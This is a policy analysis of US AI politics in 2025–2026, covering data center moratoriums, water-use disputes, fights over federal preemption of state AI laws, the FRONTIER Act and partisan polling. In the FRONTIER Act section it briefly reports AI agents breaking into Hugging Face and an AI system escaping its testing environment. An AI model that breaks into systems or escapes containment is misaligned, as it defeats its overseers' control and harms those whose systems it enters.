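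In Congress, the bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data center construction nationwide and ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. In March, Sanders's office said the safeguards should protect "the future of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, and her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". She still spoke of "existential harm", but the concern that matters most to safety advocates had become less prominent.

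*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that in July the House committee in charge of energy was not considering a pause on data center construction. On November 17, after the midterms, leading and incoming House Democrats called for one, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). Their bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who favours data centers.

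### Would fewer data centers slow frontier AI?

Blocking a data center is useful to safety advocates if it slows the growth of total computing power, if that slows the development of frontier models, and if somebody uses the extra time to make those models safer. There is good evidence that opponents can block projects, but estimates of how much they have blocked vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

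Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the highest figures for cancellations. The table compares them with Relae's count and with figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), which include projects that opponents only delayed.

| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
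|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap News | January to September | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

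The $260 billion in cancellations equals about a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest American technology companies expected to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. However, a canceled project's budget would have covered several years, and some early proposals would have failed anyway. Heatmap News still thinks its total is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

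Construction faces obstacles besides opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. It also blamed limited power and shortages of grid equipment for delays. A one-year local pause may not delay a project that would have waited two years for a grid connection anyway.

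Developers can also build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. It cites this as a reason for a federal pause, which would prevent such moves within the United States. Companies could still build abroad, though the export ban in Sanders's bill would make that harder in some countries.

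As a rough calculation, suppose the industry's total computing power doubles every 12 months and local opposition permanently removes 10% of it. The industry then reaches any given level about 1.8 months late (12 × log₂(1/0.9)). If developers relocate and rebuild half of the lost capacity, the delay falls to about 0.9 months.

Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but disputes many claims about its environmental effects, cites a much lower estimate from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan thinks a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. Under the assumptions above, a delay that short means losing less than 0.1% of computing power. His estimate may be right for a small state, but it looks too low for Texas unless progress depends only weakly on computing power.

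Companies can also protect the training of new models when computing capacity is short. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of computing power for research and training and 40 to serve customers. If it loses five units, it can raise prices or limit use until customers need only 35, and keep using 60 for research and training. Masley says that frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen sites, and that he knew of no local campaign that had blocked one. He concludes that restrictions mostly make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most dangerous work continues.

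That conclusion is a little too strong, since customers pay for much of the next generation of chips, and a company that can't serve them will eventually have less to spend on training. But this effect is slow. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a data center that opponents block today would probably not have run any models before 2028.

Delaying data centers would not necessarily make AI safer, either. Companies could use the time to improve their algorithms, and Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller American lead leaves the leader less room for safety. A national pause that ended only when safeguards were in place would avoid some of these problems, but a town's ban on data centers doesn't address testing or control of the models.

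### What would satisfy the opponents

Many officials who have paused construction want data centers on better terms. Abbott said data centers "must pay their own way, protect our grid and water". According to Hochul's announcement in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, New York will use its pause to write rules that protect electricity customers and to help towns secure millions of dollars from new projects. A developer could meet such demands with its own clean power, recycled water and a generous payment to the town, and still train the same model there.

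The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to cover the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

*Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centers. Voters favored the reply about protecting consumers and making technology companies "pay their fair share" by 44 points, and the reply about slowing or stopping construction by only four. Most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers when the poll was taken in December 2025, and opposition has hardened since, but a fair tariff would probably still satisfy many voters.

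Environmental groups also disagree about the goal. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes Third Act, a climate group, which wants a pause to allow "necessary time to get it right". Another signatory rejects data centers as an extractive industry that treats communities as disposable. Better rules could end Third Act's opposition but not the other group's. Both can still help safety advocates on other issues. For example, environmental groups have signed letters opposing preemption of state AI laws.

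### The dispute over water

The progressive group Demand Progress warns in a petition that American data centers could consume as much water as ten million Americans by 2030. The figure matches the top of the range of six to ten million that Cornell researchers projected in 2025. It includes water used to generate electricity, often at power stations far from the data center.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023. The average American uses about 82 gallons a day at home, or 30,000 a year, so this equals the home use of nearly 600,000 people. Generating electricity for the data centers consumed about 211 billion more gallons, which brings the total to the home use of roughly 7.6 million people. Company records are a more direct measure, and Google reported that its data centers worldwide consumed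 6.1 billion gallons in 2023, as much as about 200,000 Americans use at home.

The campaign's number is therefore defensible as a high projection, but someone worried about a local well could easily misunderstand it. National totals can also hide local problems. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. A resident there could make a better case with the city's records than with a statistic about ten million Americans.

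Some popular claims about data centers' water use have been wrong. Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* said that a planned Google data center in Chile would use more than 1,000 times as much water as the local population. That comparison was about a thousand times too high because of a unit error, which Hao acknowledged after Masley pointed it out. Masley also objects to a headline that seemed to blame dry taps on a data center's everyday water use, when the article was about the data center's construction.

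Safety advocates have more to lose from such errors than most campaigners. They ask legislators to trust them about dangers that nobody can yet measure, and a legislator who catches them repeating a bad water statistic has reason to doubt their other claims. They could instead support disclosure. The House version of the moratorium bill would require data centers to report their water and energy use, which would help honest critics on both sides.

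### Why building trades often want data centers

Building-trades unions represent electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers, who move from one project to the next. Data centers need extensive electrical and cooling work. If a data center employed 1,000 building workers for two years and then a permanent staff of 100, construction would provide 2,000 worker-years of employment, which the permanent staff would take 20 years to match. Employers on union projects also pay into health and pension funds for each hour worked, so members can lose benefits as well as wages during a pause.

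Neighbours see the same project differently from construction unions, because they live beside it for decades and may get few of the permanent jobs. Other unions don't depend on construction. The professors' association AAUP and the country's largest nurses' union have both endorsed the Sanders bill.

The building trades also have a popular argument. Cousens and colleagues found that high-paying union jobs were among the most appealing benefits of data centers. Safety advocates who back a construction pause would have to argue against the trades about jobs, whereas a rule on testing frontier models wouldn't directly reduce construction work. The AFL-CIO, which includes both teachers and building workers, could support such a rule with much less internal conflict.

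### Whether safety advocates should join

Safety organisations have mostly supported these campaigns from a distance. The Future of Life Institute listed unwanted data centers among the pro-human movement's targets in its statement after the midterms. PauseAI US recruits local organisers, but it does so to campaign for a global treaty and safeguards on frontier AI. Sanders's bill is the closest link between the two causes. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls him one of the few politicians to justify a data center pause on AI safety grounds.

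Supporters of joining data center opponents can point to hundreds of organised groups, voters in both parties and officials who have already used their power to stop projects. Abbott's order also weakens the objection that data center pauses would tie AI safety to the left. Even Masley, who thinks the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety, sees it as a chance to get more people thinking seriously about AI. But he notes that very few opponents gave a reason connected to AI safety when a Heatmap poll asked them to explain their views in their own words.

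Masley also fears that voters will see a construction ban as the toughest possible position on AI, so politicians who support one will feel no need to regulate the models. Brookings likewise argues that data center moratoriums are no substitute for oversight. Hochul has both regulated models and paused construction, but she signed the RAISE Act on frontier models seven months before the pause, so her record doesn't show whether a politician who has already backed a ban would still regulate models.

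Masley also worries that new recruits who see AI as a useless product that wastes water may resist the idea that it could become dangerously capable. A safety group could still speak at a zoning hearing without repeating the water claims or endorsing a ban, but it would have to persuade people who came to protect a well to care about how companies test their models too.

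## The fight over federal limits on state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Environmental groups that oppose data centers have joined unions, parents' groups, musicians and AI safety advocates in a campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws. The campaign is the largest test so far of what a broad alliance can do in Congress. In 2025 the allies defeated proposals that would have stopped states from regulating AI and would have replaced their laws with almost nothing. In 2026 two House members offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, which gave safety advocates a reason to bargain that most of their allies did not share.

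### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill by 215 to 214. One clause would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws that regulate AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

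To meet the Senate's limits on budget bills, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million in new funds, but opponents thought states could also lose their share of the existing $42 billion programme.

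Texas had just passed its own AI law, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that state leaders feared the threat to their funds would limit what they could do about a fast-moving technology. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called Cruz's provision "federal overreach" that would block protections against AI-generated child pornography. The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued more broadly that new problems with jobs or online safety would come up within ten years and that states needed to be able to respond.

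Supporters of preemption also make the practical argument that a company selling one model nationwide may have to follow every state's rules, so the strictest state can in effect set policy for the others. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

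Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. So did Steve Bannon, who campaigned against it on his *War Room* show. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published just before the vote, lists a variety of other opponents. A longshore union with over 40,000 members wanted states to be able to protect workers from automation. A road-safety group worried about self-driving cars, and the Writers Guild of America East told people to call their senators. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Common Sense Media, whose causes conflict over age checks, both opposed the moratorium. A ministry of the United Church of Christ opposed it along with other parts of the budget bill.

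### The compromise that lasted a day

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and musicians, negotiated a new version with Cruz on June 29. According to Axios (2025), it cut the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But to use an exception, a state had to show that its law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

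That condition could have cancelled the exceptions. For example, if a state required companion chatbots to check users' ages and refuse romantic conversations with minors, a chatbot company could argue in court that the exception didn't cover the law because it burdens AI systems on purpose. A coalition of more than 130 organisations made this objection, and ARI said even Tennessee's law against AI imitations of artists' voices might be preempted. Common Sense Media complained that the senators hadn't consulted it when writing the text. The groups the deal was supposed to satisfy thought their exceptions were worthless, and the deal offered unions nothing.

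On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reports that, according to Cantwell's office, Blackburn approached Cantwell about an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined them. Early on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

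### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

Far fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to remove the moratorium. By Monday night, at least four Republicans (Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul) publicly opposed it. Together with the 47 senators on the Democratic side, they had 51 votes, the minimum the amendment needed, because a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. Once the result was clear, the other Republicans gained nothing by defending an unpopular clause, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Andrews, writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reported that the revised moratorium had momentum until Blackburn backed out.

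It is hard to establish how much safety groups contributed to the moratorium's defeat. Cantwell's collection of 13 statements included one from ARI, but it was about children and musicians, and none of the 13 mentioned losing control of AI. The Republicans who broke with their party objected to deepfakes, lost jobs and the loss of states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Safety groups probably helped most with staff time and quick legal analysis. The argument about "disproportionate burden" required someone to read a new clause closely within a day, and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* relied on specialists in AI law for its summary of the changes. But Blackburn's switch was decisive, and she had been bargaining on behalf of children and artists. The moratorium might well have failed even without the safety groups, but it probably would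 have survived if Blackburn had not had to answer to parents and musicians.

### The second attempt and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put preemption in the annual defense bill. Scalise gave up in early December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to an alliance of child-safety groups, Bannon and other Trump supporters, safety advocates, and leftists such as Bernie Sanders, and concludes that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is not politically viable.

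On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, an earlier draft had the task force argue that such laws interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of their broadband funding, much as Cruz had tried to do in the budget bill.

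MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat led Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills. But the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming onerous state laws, and the number of state AI bills kept growing. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) supports a federal framework but thinks preemption will require a bargain between the parties.

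### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a bargain on June 4, 2026, in a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. Two more members of each party joined them.

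The draft's main safety rules applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Twice a year, a licensed outside auditor would have checked whether each company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Companies would have had 15 days to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report an imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day, while California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

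The draft also put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, on a permanent legal footing and authorised $100 million a year in funding for three years. But Roll Call notes that the center's powers would then have expired.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works mainly on catastrophic risk, thought this federal agency was the best part of the draft. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires audits of frontier developers. Its auditors need only follow "generally accepted" standards, and the companies they audit choose and pay them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the federal draft, the agency could have set minimum standards, written rules on conflicts of interest and revoked a bad auditor's licence. It could also have demanded better safety plans from companies such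 as xAI, whose very thin plan satisfies California's law.

Bullock also found gaps in the draft. It didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. It protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported serious dangers that were legal.

### How far the preemption reached

In return, the draft would have overridden every state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI and applied general laws, such as those against fraud, to AI companies. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal rules. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and override a California law on disclosing training data.

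The sponsors' distinction between development and use is hard to apply in practice. They defined development to include training a model, fine-tuning it, and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. A state law fining companies whose chatbots encourage children to harm themselves would nominally regulate use, but a company might be able to obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks a court would probably judge such a law by its effect, whatever its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

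On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law on automated decisions. It might also have overridden many states' rules for children's chatbots. Adam's Law, which California passed that August, could have been at risk too, because it requires companies to assess a companion chatbot before releasing it.

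Bullock was more worried about laws that states hadn't written yet. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, and he expected them to go further as the risks became harder to deny. Three years of preemption would have blocked many new state laws on AI development in 2027, 2028 and much of 2029. He therefore thought that passing the draft unchanged would do more harm than good, even though he called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

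### Who rejected the draft

Days before the text was released, ARI started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said its safeguards didn't justify the preemption.

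Other members of the 2025 alliance objected for their own reasons. Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. On June 18, the Service Employees International Union, the Center for Biological Diversity and more than 130 other groups sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to reject it (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The groups disputed the industry's main argument, saying that states had passed very few bills that actually regulate AI and had deliberately made them consistent.

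Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* reports that the state legislators who asked Congress to remove the preemption included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Trahan also heard from civic groups and local activists in her state. Industry was friendlier, but NetChoice, a technology trade group, wanted to weaken the "aggressive auditing regime" that safety advocates liked most.

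### Did the alliance tie safety groups' hands?

Anton Leicht blames the alliance in *The Flood*. Leicht, who had already warned against building a mass movement, liked the draft and thought its safety gains were real. He argues that the leading safety groups bet that growing public concern about AI would bring a better offer later, and that they also committed themselves to the allies who had beaten the moratorium. Those allies were very good at stopping a bill, but most of them "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption" for narrow AI safety rules, so a safety group that accepted the trade would have had to break with them.

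Leicht's best evidence is ARI's advertisements. He says they ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended with images of a vigil for dead children. ARI, whose first concern was catastrophic risk, had campaigned against the most ambitious federal bill on that risk without discussing its merits. Leicht worries that other politicians who care about frontier safety, but disagree with the alliance about copyright or jobs, may decide that a compromise will only bring hostile advertisements.

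Bullock's analysis weakens the charge. He did think it made no political sense for a bill with no child-safety rules to override child-safety laws that had powerful supporters. But he mainly objected to losing future state laws, and even a safety advocate with no allies could have feared losing three years of stronger laws on frontier models. Leicht also concedes that the draft probably would never have passed, so the alliance didn't deprive the safety movement of a law that summer.

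If Leicht is right that the allies can't trade preemption for frontier safety, narrowing the preemption shouldn't win many of them over. Bullock, however, predicted that most safety advocates, and some other opponents such as child-safety groups, would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only the state laws it replaced.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, seven weeks after the draft. In between, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced AI system's escape from its testing environment that same week.

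Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, and each tier has all the duties of the one below.

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases the model.
- A company with over $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
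- A company with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must also give a licensed outside verifier continuous access, so that the verifier can judge whether its precautions are adequate.

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the verifiers and write the detailed rules.

The commerce secretary could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The company could challenge the order at a hearing where the secretary had to justify it, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. No federal official could restrict a frontier model for such a risk in any other way, which would make it harder to send another secret letter like the one to Anthropic. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

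The new preemption clause covered only new state duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI, and set rules for their own purchases. This was close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock had wanted, but the sponsors' summary gave no end date for the preemption.

The bill had weaknesses that matter to safety advocates. A lab that spent billions on research but had little revenue because it had no product would avoid the audits and the verifier. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could defend a dangerous model by predicting enormous benefits. The bill also left out the draft's whistleblower protections and the $100 million a year for the testing center. These omissions may have resulted more from committee boundaries than from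 bargaining, because the bill covered only the parts of the draft that dealt with the Commerce Department.

### Who came around

On July 28 the sponsors published a collection of praise for the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for". Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was meaningfully better than the draft, and the Alliance for a Better Future praised its emergency powers and independent oversight. A youth group and a conservative family organisation that had both fought preemption were now praising a bill that included some preemption.

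The list included neither ARI nor any union. The unions' absence doesn't prove they opposed the bill, since sponsors choose whom to quote, but the bill offered them little. The July version dropped the June draft's provisions for research on AI's effects on workers and better data on layoffs.

The clearest convert was Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because its preemption was too broad. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, the group backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to the catastrophic risks the federal rules addressed. These endorsements support Bullock's prediction more than Leicht's, but they don't settle the argument, because most of the 130 groups that signed the June letter haven't endorsed the new bill.

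Some supporters wanted more changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI audits, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, so without that change there could be a gap of six months or longer between the state laws and the federal rules.

### From a ceiling to a floor

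Trahan changed the preemption clause again on November 19, about two weeks after the midterms. Broadband Breakfast reports that her revised summary replaces it with floor preemption, a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three days but couldn't allow 30.

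| Version | Main federal rules | State laws it would override | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 4 | Safety plans; audits twice a year; incident reports; $100 million a year for a testing center | All laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Regulate the use of AI; apply general laws |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Safety frameworks; yearly audits; continuous checks on the largest companies; incident reports; emergency orders | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | The same, with explicit protection for laws on minors and state purchasing |
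| Trahan's revision, November 19 | An updated version of the July rules, with the full text still to come | Only laws less protective than the bill | Set stricter rules on the same subjects |

A federal floor removes the main objection of the groups that rejected the June draft, but also most of what industry and Obernolte wanted from the deal, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. The House sponsors described the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but Trahan's revision would allow one. The change makes more sense after the election than before it. In June, Axios predicted that a Democratic House would probably start from its own AI framework, with fewer concessions on preemption.

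### Senator Blackburn's larger bargain

Sen. Marsha Blackburn tried to give each ally something in a single bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she released in draft on March 18, 2026. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she promised one national rulebook that protects "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She had refused to override state laws in 2025 when Congress offered no protections in return, and her draft set out the protections she wanted.

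The bill includes the Kids Online Safety Act for parents' groups and, for performers, the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict unauthorised digital copies of people. According to Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an earlier version would have made AI developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to users. That version also covered frontier models and AI's effects on jobs.

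A bundle like this can attract groups that would ignore a bill on frontier models, but it also attracts the opponents of each part. The House has refused to accept the Kids Online Safety Act's duty of care, for example, and civil liberties groups dislike age checks. The bundle could also weaken safety advocates' coalition. If Congress gave parents and performers what they wanted along with a single set of national rules, those allies would have less reason to keep defending state laws on frontier models.

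Blackburn worked on the draft with the White House and hoped to lead the Senate's effort, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). She and Cruz later met Trump to discuss it. IAPP reports that the president gave no final endorsement and that Cruz at first doubted the bill could pass but reportedly later supported it.

### The stalled Senate talks

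Cruz was also negotiating a separate safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Soon after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that people close to the talks saw this as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. But within a day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

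*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said the two parties had no agreement and that his committee couldn't take up a bill until after the election. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report, based on unnamed sources, that the three senators had been close to a deal until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the report is right, the alliance wasn't the only obstacle.

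### What refusal won and what it cost

The offers to opponents of preemption improved considerably over 17 months. In June 2025, the offer was a five-year moratorium on state AI laws with doubtful exceptions. A year later, the sponsors offered three years of preemption along with a federal safety regime, then preemption on only three subjects, and finally a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

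Refusal did much to narrow the preemption. The sponsors said they had rewritten the clause in response to criticism, and Public Knowledge's change of position shows that the criticism was specific enough to act on. Events probably did more to produce the stronger safety rules. Mythos brought Trahan into the negotiations, and the emergency powers addressed problems that the Anthropic letter had exposed. The Democrats' victory in November also gave Trahan more bargaining power, and the alliance can claim only a small part of the credit for that.

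Little time has been lost so far. Revising the draft took seven weeks, and there is no sign that the Senate would have passed the original in 2026. State laws stayed in force while Congress argued, so the delay didn't leave frontier developers unregulated. Health advocates who rejected the 1997 tobacco deal could similarly fall back on state and local action.

But no bill had passed by late November 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new term starts in January. Even if a new version became law in June 2027, the main rules wouldn't be due until that December. Until then, federal officials who see a dangerous model have no better tools than the ones they used against Anthropic. Bullock thinks the need for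 a proper system is so urgent that critics who reject every bargain should propose one of their own.

Floor preemption may be the best offer yet for the alliance, but it may also be harder to pass. A bill needs several Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and then the signature of a president who has asked for one national standard. A floor would not create a single standard, because states could keep adding their own requirements to it.

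## Republicans, Democrats and campaign money

Such a bill is less likely to win enough Republican votes if AI becomes a partisan issue, as climate change did. Eighty-nine senators voted in 1990 for a law that used cap and trade to reduce acid rain, and a Republican president signed it. When the House voted on cap and trade for carbon emissions in 2009, only eight Republicans supported it.

### How climate change became partisan

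In the late 1990s, just under half of Republicans and just under half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. They moved even further apart on how much the issue mattered. In January 2020, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

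Many political scientists attribute the partisan divide over climate change to signals from party leaders. Most voters don't have time to study climate science, so they adopt the opinions of politicians they trust. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after President Clinton's 1997 campaign for the Kyoto climate treaty and found that the campaign widened the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Signals from party leaders can also push the other party's voters away. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and argued that many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to the Democrats they saw promoting climate action.

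Other researchers put more weight on organised interests. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman found that more than 92% of 141 books disputing environmental problems were linked to conservative think tanks. Conservative broadcasters then gave sceptics a large audience. Identity matters too. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the most scientifically literate Americans were also the most divided over climate change, which suggests that people use what they know to defend their own side's view.

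People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In an experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a statement about rising temperatures after reading about free-market solutions, but only 22% did after reading about regulation.

These explanations are hard to separate because politicians, donors and broadcasters all shifted in the same years. But they suggest different precautions for AI safety advocates. If Merkley and Stecula are right, advocates should worry about who speaks for the cause. Campbell and Kay's result is a reason to worry about what the bills contain.

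### Where the parties stand on AI

So far, Republican and Democratic voters are about equally uneasy about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew surveys from March and June 2025. The table also includes a Gallup survey from spring 2025 and three 2026 surveys, by the AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

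| Survey | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 83% | 88% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Human control with strong oversight is better than fast, lightly regulated development | 73% of Trump voters | 89% of Harris voters |
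| Annenberg, February and March 2026 | Worried about losing own job or hours to AI (employed people) | 32% | 50% |
| Pew, March 2025 | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |
| Pew, March 2025 | Trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively | 33% | 54% |
| Pew, March 2025 | Distrust China to regulate AI effectively | 81% | 73% |

Large majorities in both parties support safeguards, but they disagree about who should enforce them. The question about the United States came two months after President Trump took office, so the answers probably reflect trust in his government as much as views on AI. The gap over the European Union suggests that Republicans may be hard to persuade to support a treaty modelled on European law. Any treaty that includes China faces distrust from both parties.

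The near tie on general concern may not last. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The Republican share then fell by nine points while the Democratic share rose by five. If both trends continued at that pace, the Democratic share would be about 15 points higher than the Republican share by mid-2027. That gap would still be much smaller than the partisan gap over climate, which also took years to open.

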